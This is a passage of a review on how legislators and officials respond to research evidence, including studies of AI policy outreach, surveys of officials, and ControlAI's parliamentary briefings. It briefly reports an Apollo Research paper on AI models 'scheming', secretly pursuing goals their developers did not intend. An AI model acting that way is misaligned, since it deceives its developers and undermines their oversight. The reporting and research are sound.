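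*Writing your representatives* uses the two constituent experiments to estimate the cost of passing laws, including laws on AI. Its estimates are about $3.1 million for a bill in California and $58 million for one in Congress, counting the value of volunteers' time. These figures extrapolate far from one bill in each of two states. Members of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so a few more would stand out much less than they did in New Hampshire. The review adjusts for population and for the greater attention Congress receives, but the second adjustment is a guess. According to the review, the model applies only to campaigns of ordinary size.

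It is also unclear whether information mainly affects undecided members. Zelizer's results fit that idea if "undecided" means leaning toward a bill without having signed it. But members may leave a bill unsigned because they have never heard of it, have doubts about it, or rarely sign anything. Researchers would have to record members' views before the briefings to tell these reasons apart. That may be difficult, because Zelizer found legislators more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know.

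### Whether colleagues pass information on

A briefing may also influence legislators who did not attend it. Most members of the Southern legislature shared office suites, so Zelizer combined data from the two years of briefings and looked at members who had not been briefed on a bill but whose officemate had.

| Who received the staffer's briefing on a bill | Increase in the member's cosponsorship |
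|---|---|
| Only the member | 4.5 points (standard error 1.9) |
| Only an officemate | 3.5 points (1.6) |
| Both | 11.8 points (2.9) |

Briefing a member's officemate seems to have been nearly 80 percent as effective as briefing the member, although that ratio is uncertain because it combines two imprecise estimates. Briefing both had a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, which suggests that hearing about a bill twice, or having someone to discuss it with, helps. This extra benefit is only just statistically significant.

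The officemate effect was 8.6 points on bills that reached the House floor and 0.3 points on bills that failed in committee. Zelizer's explanation is that members ask a colleague's advice only when they have to take a position. They may also have copied an officemate's signature without learning anything about the bill. Officemates were often friends from neighboring districts, so the information may have spread through friendship rather than through sharing an office.

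Other studies have found less evidence that legislators influence one another. In *Information Spillovers* (2014), Coppock reanalyzed the New Mexico experiment and at first concluded that the poll results had spread between legislators with similar ideologies, making the total effect twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. A 2016 correction traced this result to a coding error, and the corrected analysis did not find sufficient evidence of spreading. But *Models, Methods and Network Topology* (2016) notes that the experiment had too little statistical power to detect such an effect. Zelizer also cites a study of the US Congress's office lottery that found no important influence between office neighbors, though they may have less contact than people who share a suite.

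Observational research offers some evidence that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change whom they follow when different members become the best informed, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

Group discussion may also increase support for a bill. In a third experiment, members of a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at their meetings. Zelizer found that these bills gained more cosponsors and votes, with the largest change among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. The one-to-one briefings had mostly moved members who already tended to agree with the sponsor. Discussion among colleagues may reassure members about the other party's bills in a way that a staffer's report does not, but the two experiments covered different bills and legislators.

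### Technical evidence on a contested vote

None of these experiments sent legislators technical evidence about a prominent, contested issue and then measured their votes. Such an experiment would be the most relevant to AI rules that companies or party leaders oppose.

Ethics partly explain the gap, because an experiment that changes votes can change the law for people who never agreed to take part. Zelizer therefore chose only issues with broad support in both parties, and got approval from party leaders and the bills' sponsors. Leaders would be less likely to let a researcher brief half their members before a close vote.

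The other obstacle is the small number of legislators. Zelizer analyzed 1,216 member-bill pairs, but a single major bill gives only one final vote per member. Even if all 435 members of the US House took part and half received a briefing, the standard error of the estimated effect on an evenly split vote would be almost 5 percentage points. Such an experiment could miss an effect as large as the one Zelizer found on cosponsorship, although adjusting for party would make the estimate more precise.

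Researchers could instead study a contested issue across many state legislatures that are considering similar bills. A nonpartisan legislative office would give some randomly chosen members a briefing on the technical evidence and others a meeting of the same length about the bill's procedure. The researchers would ask members' views before the meetings and record their votes afterward. They would need to assign all members who share an office suite to the same kind of meeting, because otherwise members might pass the evidence to colleagues in the comparison group.

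## What officials and their staff say helps them use research

In the experiments on legislators, researchers chose what to send and measured the response. Many more studies ask officials what helps them use research and what gets in the way. This approach can cover ministers, budget disputes and other subjects that researchers can't study with randomized experiments. But it works only if officials know what influences them and are willing to say so.

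### Reviews of barriers and facilitators

In 2002, Simon Innvær and colleagues published a systematic review of interviews with health policymakers about what helps and hinders their use of research. A systematic review searches for every study of a question that meets rules fixed in advance. According to a summary by Bedregal (2003), *Personal contact with researchers may increase policy-makers' use of evidence in decision-making*, they found 24 studies with 2,041 interviews. Ten of the studies came from the United States.

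Personal contact with researchers and timely, relevant research were the most common answers about what helped officials and their staff use research. Each came up in 13 studies, only about half the total. Clear policy recommendations came up in 11. The most common barriers were a lack of personal contact (11 studies), research that was late or irrelevant (9), mistrust (8), and struggles over power and budgets (7).

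*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvær and colleagues, 2014) extended the search to all policy fields and to other respondents, such as researchers and managers. It found 145 more studies, most of them still about health. The table shows how many studies named each main factor.

| Factor | Named as a facilitator | Named as a barrier |
|---|---|---|
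| Access to research | 65 | 63 |
| Collaboration | 49 | 8 |
| Clear, relevant and reliable findings | 46 | 54 |
| Relationship with policymakers | 39 | 8 |
| Relationship with researchers or information staff | 37 | 8 |
| Format of the findings | 26 | 18 |
| Timing and opportunity | 24 | 42 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 22 | 26 |
| Costs | 11 | 25 |

Respondents mostly mentioned collaboration and relationships as helping them use research, and timing and costs as hindering it. Eight studies reported a lack of contact as a barrier, but one would expect more if it often kept officials from using research. People may credit a good working relationship when they use research and blame the deadline when they don't.

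The ranking also depends on how researchers group the answers. Oliver and colleagues describe relationships and collaboration as the most mentioned facilitator, but access has the highest count in their table. When they combined the factors into broad themes, contact and collaboration was a facilitator in 98 studies, and organization and resources, which includes access, was a facilitator in 99.

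An update, *What factors influence evidence use in policy?* (2026), covers 2,199 studies from 2012 to 2022, about 15 times as many as the 2014 review. The most common factor is now the relevance of the evidence, followed by organizational factors such as staff, skills and support from managers. Relationships may have become less of a problem, or researchers may have become more interested in organizations. The update also covers only publications in English, according to the EPPI-Centre's *Barfac visualisation* (2024), an online tool for exploring the update's data.

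Researchers have studied legislatures far less. *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures?* (Ouimet, 2023) summarizes a review that found only 21 studies, most of them from the United States. Legislators found research easier to use when it was short and clear, arrived at the right moment and came from someone they knew and trusted, and when they had not yet formed an opinion. They used research less on controversial or familiar issues, or when it contradicted their own view. This fits the briefing experiments in the Southern legislature, where research increased support for little-known bills, mainly among members who already leaned toward them.

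Ouimet lists trust as something that can both help and hinder the use of research. Research from a trusted person is easier to use, but some legislators trust people more than research, and some ignore findings that a lobbyist they rely on does not accept.

### How state legislators describe their use of research

Between 2015 and 2017, Karen Bogenschneider, Elizabeth Day and Emily Parrott interviewed 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, 60 percent of those they approached. They also interviewed 32 legislators whom colleagues had nominated as exemplary in their use of research, and 13 other people, including governors, legislative analysts and lobbyists. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* describes how they compared the answers with four theories of research use.

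The legislators often mentioned four uses of research that the theories had mostly left out: earning a reputation among colleagues as a reliable source, educating others, asking better questions, and making debate more constructive. One legislator explained that colleagues have to understand an issue before anyone can persuade them. If they trust the person explaining it, persuasion may not be necessary.

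These answers suggest that members have a reason to learn the evidence even for positions they already hold, because getting the facts right gives them influence over other members. This motive could help explain why briefings in the Southern legislature seemed to affect the officemates of the members who received them.

The interviews are more flattering to legislators than Ouimet's review, in which most studies found that legislators used research symbolically or tactically, to support a position or gain an advantage. The two accounts overlap, though, since some of the legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin said they asked questions to cast doubt on an opponent's research or expose a hidden motive. A legislator could also describe a speech as educating colleagues while an observer might call it tactical. Legislators who agree to a long interview with a professor about research may also value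 research more than those who decline.

Surveys reach more legislators, but the legislators usually only rate a list of features. Purtle, Dodson and Brownson, in *Political party, ideology, and variations in research dissemination preferences*, analyzed a 2012 telephone survey in which 862 state legislators answered 31 rating questions. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials* sorted state legislators into four groups by their answers. The "pragmatic consumers," 36 percent of the total, wanted research that was unbiased, available when they needed it and clear about cost-effectiveness. The "constituent-oriented decision makers" put more weight on research about their own state, delivered by someone they trusted. A third group rated nearly everything a high priority, and a fourth had little interest in research.

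Ratings of this kind let a legislator call every feature important, and researchers then can't tell which one to provide when a page has room for only one. The experiment by Vivalt, Coville and KC with development-bank audiences avoided this problem by making participants choose between programs, so they had to weigh a local recommendation against a larger measured effect.

### How aides filter research

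Legislators can describe only the research that reached them, and Weiss found that congressional aides choose most of what members read. Ouimet lists staff who lack the capacity to screen and translate research as a barrier to using it, and committees with their own research staff as a help.

This filtering affects what members say in interviews. Suppose an aide receives forty reports on school funding and has an hour to prepare a memo. The aide opens the six from familiar organizations, drops four that are too long, and summarizes the other two. If an interviewer later asks what makes research useful, the member may say it should be short and come from a trusted source. The aide had already removed the 38 reports that didn't fit that description, so the member can't know whether one of them would have been more persuasive.

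Aides and members may also want different things from a brief. The two groups preferred different briefs in the 2009 mammography trial, though this could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a brief designed for members could fail with the aides who open their mail.

In the congressional trial by Crowley and colleagues, the respondents who came to value research more as a way to understand issues were mostly aides. An aide who learns about a subject from researchers might present the options differently without mentioning any study. The research would then have affected the member's choice, but the member would not know to report it.

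### Why the counts do not rank the barriers

Reviewers count a factor once for each study that reports it, whether it stopped every decision in that study or only one respondent mentioned it. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight their counts, and they did not assess the quality of the studies. A few interviews could therefore count as much as a survey of hundreds of people. Their 145 studies also included 13 systematic reviews, so the same finding could be counted twice.

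A low count can mean that officials have already solved a problem. Mouthaan and Oliver examined the updated review's 85 education studies for the OECD and found that contact and collaboration came up less often than in other fields. They suggest that education officials and researchers may already be in regular contact, but warn that the data cannot show how much each factor matters.

The US cities studied by DellaVigna and colleagues had nearly everything that officials commonly say helps them use research, including evidence about their own residents, regular contact with the researchers, and a short report in plain language. They still left most of the tested messages unused. DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame inertia, but the 2014 review has no category for existing routines. When the researchers asked about these particular messages, city staff pointed to decision-makers' priorities.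 Asking about a specific failure may therefore get a more useful answer than asking about barriers in general.

### Who answered, and what they had reason to say

Of the 145 studies in the 2014 review, 109 reported people's perceptions. Only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials used evidence, and 11 reported direct observation. Academics wrote or co-wrote 137, and three studies listed policymakers as authors.

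Many of the perceptions came from people other than officials. Researchers were among the respondents in 49 studies and often outnumbered the policymakers and practitioners. This matters most for claims about officials' shortcomings. According to Oliver and colleagues, 91 percent of the findings about policymakers' characteristics, such as their research skills, came from studies of perceptions, and half of these were the perceptions of researchers. A finding that officials do not understand research may therefore reflect what academics think of officials. Weiss and Weiss had already found that social scientists underestimated how much officials cared about scientific merit.

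The balance had changed little by the time of the update. Mouthaan and Oliver report that 52 percent of the update's studies collected policymakers' views or experiences and 46 percent collected researchers'. Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues (2025) limited their review, *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research*, to policymakers' perspectives because earlier accounts had come mainly from researchers.

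Officials' own answers may also be biased. It is easier for an official to say that the research came too late, which reflects badly on nobody in the office, than to admit that the minister had already decided or that nobody looked for any. Oliver and colleagues note that respondents may fear audits of their performance, and ask why policymakers do not put more effort into removing the barriers that concern policymakers themselves.

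Self-reports are still useful for things officials know directly, such as whether their office has access to academic journals or whether a report arrived before the vote. Researchers can also ask for answers that they can check. In *Identifying public health policymakers' sources*, Oliver asked officials in Greater Manchester to name the individuals they went to for information. Researchers can then interview the people named, which isn't possible when an official says only that relationships matter.

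### A field that rarely watches officials at work

Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær, three of the researchers behind the 2014 review, argue in *New directions in evidence-based policy research* (2014) that the field has collected opinions about research use for decades but has rarely observed it. Studies keep finding the same barriers in rich and poor countries, and in health and criminal justice, where one would expect officials to face different problems. The barriers may be universal, or the answers may be similar because researchers keep asking similar questions in surveys and short interviews.

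Oliver and colleagues criticize three assumptions. The first is that a gap separates researchers and officials, as in Caplan's theory of two communities. Interviewing each group separately about the other tends to produce accounts of a gap.

The second assumption is that officials seldom use evidence. Nobody has measured how much they use, and academics have taken this lack of data as confirming their belief. Most researchers look for the use of academic research and pay less attention to the other information officials rely on, such as local crime figures, rents or patient records. They could therefore classify a housing official who checks rent data every week as someone who ignores evidence.

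The third assumption is that policy would improve if officials used more research. Oliver and colleagues found little evidence for this, because most tests of ways to increase research use measure only whether officials used research or intended to. The US city trials are a partial exception, because DellaVigna and colleagues could estimate how much better the results would have been if the cities had adopted every message that worked.

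The critics want researchers to begin with the policy process, follow officials at work, and find out what information they normally use. This would reveal influences that officials forget or prefer not to mention. But an observer can follow only a few offices, and officials may behave differently while someone is watching. Researchers would also still need experiments, because observation cannot show what an official would have decided without the evidence.

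Some studies already do what they ask. According to *Mapping the Qualitative Evidence Base on the Use of Research Evidence*, 68 studies, about a fifth of the qualitative research on health policy, examined the role of research in a particular decision or policy change. The 2026 update found 877 studies of efforts to increase evidence use, 379 of which evaluated the effort. *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews what such efforts achieve. But Mouthaan and Oliver report that only 26 of the 2,199 studies in the update looked at how policymakers use evidence from randomized trials.

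### Local data: what legislators said and what they opened

Researchers can compare what legislators said about local data and economic evidence with what their offices did. In a 2017 survey of 475 state legislators, respondents, especially Republicans, rated both as extremely important in material about mental health and substance use. Purtle and colleagues then ran a field experiment with e-mails about child maltreatment and other harmful childhood experiences. The first e-mail reached 6,509 state legislators in March 2021, and a second followed two weeks later.

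The researchers randomly assigned each state to one of three versions of the e-mail. One gave national figures, one gave figures for the legislator's own state, and one added what child maltreatment costs the state's public services. The subject lines also differed, so recipients could see part of the content before opening the e-mail.

| Version | Opened the first e-mail | Opened the second e-mail |
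|---|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 20.9% |

State figures alone did not clearly increase interest. Among Republicans they seemed to reduce interest in the first e-mail: 11.3 percent opened the version with state figures, compared with 17.8 percent for the version with national figures. Adding costs raised the rate among Democrats from 19.3 percent with national figures to 28.4 percent, but made almost no difference among Republicans (17.8 and 17.4 percent). Republicans had put more emphasis on economic evidence in the survey, yet they responded less to it in the e-mails.

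The experiment provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers assigned whole states to each version, so they had only 50 units to compare, and offices in the same state tended to respond alike. After accounting for this, the analysis found no statistically significant differences between versions. The trial could reliably detect a difference in the odds of opening an e-mail only if it was more than sixfold. Some mail systems also block the invisible image that records an opening, so a whole legislature could wrongly appear uninterested.

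Several explanations could also reconcile the survey with the experiment. Legislators may have answered the survey while their aides dealt with the e-mails, since the tracking could not distinguish members from staff. A Republican who wants to know what programs cost may still suspect that a university's e-mail about the cost of child maltreatment is a request for more spending. Local figures might matter to someone reading a brief without making them more likely to open it. Only about 3 percent of the offices clicked through to the brief after the first e-mail, with no significant difference between versions.

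On this evidence, policymakers' stated preferences about local data do not match their behavior, but that conclusion is tentative. Purtle and colleagues note that some earlier experiments in the United States and Britain found that local data increased policymakers' engagement. The experiment gave more support to some studies in the 2014 review, which had reported that left-leaning and female policymakers were more likely to use research. Democrats and women in the experiment were more likely to open the first e-mail and to click on the brief.

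### Personal contact: who gets a meeting

The experimental results are somewhat more consistent with officials' preference for personal contact. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Engaging Policymakers* says policymakers prefer to hear about findings directly from researchers. Every e-mail in the experiment by Purtle and colleagues offered a consultation with the lead researcher, but only 16 offices asked for one after the first e-mail and 22 after the second. In the Southern legislature, all 76 members in the first experiment agreed to meet Zelizer, who was working for a caucus of their colleagues. The congressional offices in the trial by Crowley and colleagues also met researchers, after program staff had asked the offices what they were working on.

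"Personal contact" in the reviews may therefore mean contact with someone officials already have a reason to see. An offer from a stranger about a subject the office isn't working on doesn't seem to count, even though it gives officials the direct access to researchers they say they want.

Innvær and colleagues warned that contact could also encourage officials to use research selectively. A researcher who knows a legislator well may learn which findings are welcome, and the legislator may call the researcher whose results usually help. The counts do not measure this risk, because both could truthfully tell an interviewer that their relationship had increased the use of evidence.

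## What experiments and surveys show about officials and AI

Few researchers have studied how officials respond to evidence about AI. One field experiment measured which e-mails about AI drew a response from legislators' offices. Several surveys recorded what officials thought of AI, and one advocacy group has published detailed accounts of its meetings with politicians.

### An e-mail experiment with state legislators

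In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to e-mail more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports the results of this experiment, which tested whether stories engage legislators as well as facts do on a technical subject. Each office received one of six versions of the e-mail, chosen at random. All six invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

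The versions combined three types of content with two ways of presenting AI. The first type told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. The second gave neutral expert information with fact sheets. The third, used as the comparison, described the think tank and linked to its website. Half the versions emphasized economic and international competition, and the other half emphasized social and ethical effects.

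Schiff and Schiff measured whether someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the background e-mail, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The paper's abstract gives only these relative increases, without the click, registration and attendance rates or the margins of error, so the size of the effect in offices is unclear.

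If 10 percent of offices responded to the background e-mail, the response rates would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that is a difference of about 15 offices, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that stories work less well than facts, but it does not show that they work equally well.

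The background e-mail had no story or fact sheet about AI, so it also gave offices less to respond to. Part of the increase may have occurred only because legislators would rather read about a subject than about an organization.

Offices responded about equally to e-mails about competition and e-mails about ethics, regardless of party. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, which makes it harder to reach the legislators with the least access to information. Offices also engaged more in states with less experience of AI legislation, so some of the interest may have come from the subject's novelty. Schiff and Schiff sent the e-mails about a year before ChatGPT came out, and the same e-mails might get less engagement now.

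The experiment measured attention rather than belief. An aide could have clicked on the link, as could a legislator who dismissed the worries about AI. Stories may also attract readers without persuading them. In the trial of zoning briefs by Dodson and colleagues, stories were much less likely than conventional briefs to convince local officials that there was a strong reason to act.

In another field experiment, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023), researchers sent legislators e-mails written by an AI model. As the title suggests, the study is about whether legislators can recognize such messages. It does not cover their views on AI's risks.

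### Surveys of local officials, members of Parliament and security professionals

Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023 and found much more support for AI regulation in the second survey. But different officials answered each time, so the surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. The mix of parties does not explain the rise, because Republicans, who were less likely to support regulation, made up a larger share of the second sample (59 percent) than of the first (55 percent).

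Most other answers seemed stable. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for any specific policy. This is hard to reconcile with the large increase in the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative.

Part of the explanation may be that the main analysis treated "don't know" as a neutral answer. In a second analysis, Hatz and colleagues estimated what the people who chose it would otherwise have said. The 2023 officials then looked significantly more pessimistic than the 2022 officials about the economy, democracy and misinformation. So the officials' expectations may have changed more than the main analysis suggests.

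Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. If that pattern holds, evidence that convinces both parties of a danger may still leave them divided over what to do about it.

The surveys also included a small experiment. Before asking about AI's effect up to 2100, Hatz and colleagues told randomly chosen respondents to think about children born in their community, some of whom might still be alive then. Answers shifted 0.12 points toward optimism on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27. The prompt contained no technical evidence, so we can infer little from this result about how officials would respond to such evidence.

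Surveys of other officials record their views at only one point in time. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 44 percent of British members of Parliament (MPs) felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It asked respondents how they weigh AI's risks, including loss of control, against the strategic reasons to deploy it. Neither survey focused on legislative staff.

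### How AI became a party issue in the states

After their e-mail experiment, Schiff and Schiff invited the same population of state legislators to take a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) analyzes the answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2 percent of those invited took part. They may have been unusually interested in AI, and some may have read the think tank's e-mails shortly before the survey.

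| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

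Jacobson and colleagues interpret the similar answers as agreement between the parties. But the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so it could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points. The differences over policing and weapons are too large to attribute to the small sample.

The survey also asked legislators which of seven groups they should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on AI's social and ethical implications, legislators in both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average. Legislators in both parties may therefore be willing to consider technical evidence from universities, at least on specific questions.

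To see how legislators behaved when they had to vote, Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws in three states:

| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened tools that assess defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews | Support from both parties |
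| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers that use AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems and report the results | Divided by party |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans split |

Researchers have identified four things that can turn AI into a partisan issue: how legislators define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls under. The parties tended to agree on transparency and privacy but divided over racial bias.

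The Idaho bill shows how this can affect the use of evidence. It originally required proof that the assessment tools were free of bias. One opponent, speaking for the state's defense lawyers, called algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem" and said the existing bail system was already unfair. The Republican sponsor then gained support without settling whether the tools were biased, arguing mainly that nobody could see how they weighed different factors. Legislators removed the requirement for proof.

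A concrete failure also helped the bill. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told the legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program. According to Jacobson and colleagues, this interested some who had opposed the bill. But evidence about algorithms was not the only cause of the unanimous vote. A trade association for bail insurers had helped draft the bill, and its members stood to lose business if the tools led courts to release more people without bail.

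Testimony from academics may have helped win Republican votes for a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition. Six academics testified in favor of the bill, and some Republicans voted for it. No academic testified on the insurance bill the year before, and Republicans opposed it. But ten insurance associations had testified against that bill or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses opposed the limits on facial recognition. Republicans may have responded to the weaker industry opposition instead.

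With so few cases, it is difficult to tell which of the four possible triggers mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could not see whether partisanship had stopped others. The cases concern hiring, insurance and criminal justice, and legislators may divide differently over catastrophic risks from AI.

### ControlAI's record of briefing UK parliamentarians

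ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It briefs politicians individually and asks them to support a public statement. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by mid-May 2025 supported the statement.

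By February 2026 the group had given 140 first briefings, 126 to politicians and 14 to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts more than 100 supporters by then, from the UK Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Staff and MPs had wrongly predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction."

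A signature is public, so it is better evidence of commitment than a polite remark after a meeting, but it does not show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is. The statement first notes that prominent scientists and company leaders have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that specialized AI brings benefits, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. An MP could sign mainly because they want the government to keep that promise.

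ControlAI first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction. Later, supporters introduced their colleagues. Since politicians could decline a briefing, those who accepted may have been more open to the group's message than those who never replied.

García Martínez reports no measure of what the politicians believed about AI risk before the briefings. According to the earlier account, an estimated 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, but this does not show how dangerous they thought it was.

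*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author, reports a higher success rate. It counts 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and gives a "conversion rate" of about 48.5 percent, leaving out politicians who signed without a meeting or already supported the cause. But an MP who had worried about AI for years could still count as a convert if they signed after first hearing of the statement at a briefing.

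If each of about 160 meetings had involved one new politician, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters would have signed without being persuaded at a briefing. The exact split is uncertain because some meetings were follow-ups and others may have included several politicians. But the estimate fits García Martínez's account that support began to spread between colleagues after the first 40 or 50 signatures.

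The rate may have risen from one in three to nearly one in two because ControlAI improved its pitch, or because politicians felt safer signing once others had. It may also have been calculated differently in the two accounts. García Martínez acknowledges outside influences, including the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Constituents also sent more than 10,000 e-mails through ControlAI's website, and lgonza and the co-author credit those e-mails with roughly 5 to 10 signatures.

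They also compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. One of these, Zero Hour, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill. By this measure ControlAI recruited quickly, with about three staff briefing politicians. But the campaigns asked for different commitments, and the comparison measures how fast politicians signed, not how much their beliefs changed. Both co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest.

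Growth may also have slowed. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters, about the same as in May, though the reporter may have used an older figure.

### From signatures to speeches and bills

ControlAI's supporters have also raised the subject in Parliament, but some of that activity is not independent evidence that they changed their minds. In a House of Lords debate on January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, he thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech. He may well have believed what he said, but counting speeches to measure the campaign's influence would partly count the campaign's own work.

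In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government order AI systems or data centers to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills individual MPs introduce without government backing very rarely become law.

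These steps still matter to the campaign, because an MP who sponsors a bill does more than one who signs a statement. They also show what outside help can do for politicians with few staff. As in the congressional trial by Crowley and colleagues, the help may have worked partly by saving them time.

### Technical evidence in the briefings

Even if the briefings changed politicians' minds, technical evidence may not have been the reason. García Martínez recommends opening with the list of scientists and company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, because the claim then comes from people with more authority than an advocate. The briefings also used opinion polls, newspaper articles and comparisons with safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft.

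The main technical evidence that García Martínez describes was a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The paper reports experiments on "scheming," in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A video of less than two minutes explains the main results. ControlAI did not compare politicians who saw this material with those who heard the pitch without it, so its records cannot show whether the experiments persuaded anyone.

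ControlAI could find out more with little extra effort. Its few advisers cannot approach every politician at once, so they could contact politicians in random order and compare those approached early with those still waiting. A short questionnaire before each meeting would record prior beliefs. However, early supporters talk to colleagues who are still waiting, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

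### Demonstrations and policy exercises

None of these randomized studies tested whether a technical demonstration of AI risk, such as an AI system deceiving its user or breaking into a computer, changes officials' beliefs. Schiff and Schiff sent stories and fact sheets, and Hatz and colleagues asked respondents to imagine the future.

Advocates have some reason to think demonstrations would help. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes." Someone with that impression could learn more from watching a system do something difficult than from reading a report. García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys the coming changes better than any polished pitch.

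A backflip demonstrates a machine's ability without showing that it is dangerous. An official who sees an impressive demonstration might conclude that the government should restrict AI, or that it should develop AI faster than China does. Researchers running a trial would therefore have to ask officials separately what they think AI can do, how likely they think serious harm is, and what they want the government to do.

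Policy exercises, in which officials act out their response to an imagined crisis, are even harder to interpret. Participants hear a scenario, argue with colleagues and practice making decisions in the same session, so if they leave more worried, any of these could be the cause. The organizers also write the scenario, so participants may learn what the organizers fear without learning how likely it is. Attendance lists and favorable comments afterward cannot show that participants changed their beliefs. To measure the effect of an exercise, organizers would need to ask participants for their estimates before and after it, then compare any change with that of similar officials who spent the same time only discussing the subject.

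## Senior officials reported to have changed their views on AI risk

Accounts of presidents, ministers and their closest advisers changing their views on AI risk come mostly from journalists, aides and advocates. Many describe an official who had dismissed the risk, then saw something alarming and began to take it seriously. As with ControlAI's records, often nobody had asked the officials beforehand what they believed.

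### A test for accounts of changed minds

A reader can check such an account for six things, each of which deals with a different way it could mislead.

| What to look for | What could be wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A dated earlier view | The official may have been worried all along |
| A known exposure to evidence | The official may never have seen the evidence |
| A later view, from the official or a witness | Someone may have guessed the official's beliefs from a policy |
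| A costly action | The official may only have said what an audience wanted to hear |
| A source without a stake | The person telling the story may benefit from it |
| Rival explanations | An election, a new adviser or a lobbying campaign may explain the change better |

An action is good evidence that an official thinks a danger is likely only if it has a substantial downside, because officials can reasonably act on a danger they think unlikely. Suppose a meeting with bank executives takes $1 million worth of their time and would prevent a $1 billion loss if an attack were coming. The meeting is worth holding if the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand, so the official who calls it may still think an attack very unlikely. An action is stronger evidence of belief if it angers allies, loses votes or commits the government to something hard to undo.

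An account that fails the test may still be true, since officials can change their minds without leaving any record, and even one that passes is a case account with no comparison group. Reporters are also probably more likely to write about an official who was shaken by a demonstration than about one who was unmoved. It therefore helps to look for officials who saw similar evidence and did not change their views.

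### Vance, Bessent and Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed recent case involves the Trump administration and Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said that Mythos, when a user directed it to, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners.

The Trump administration was initially wary of AI regulation. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no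 longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

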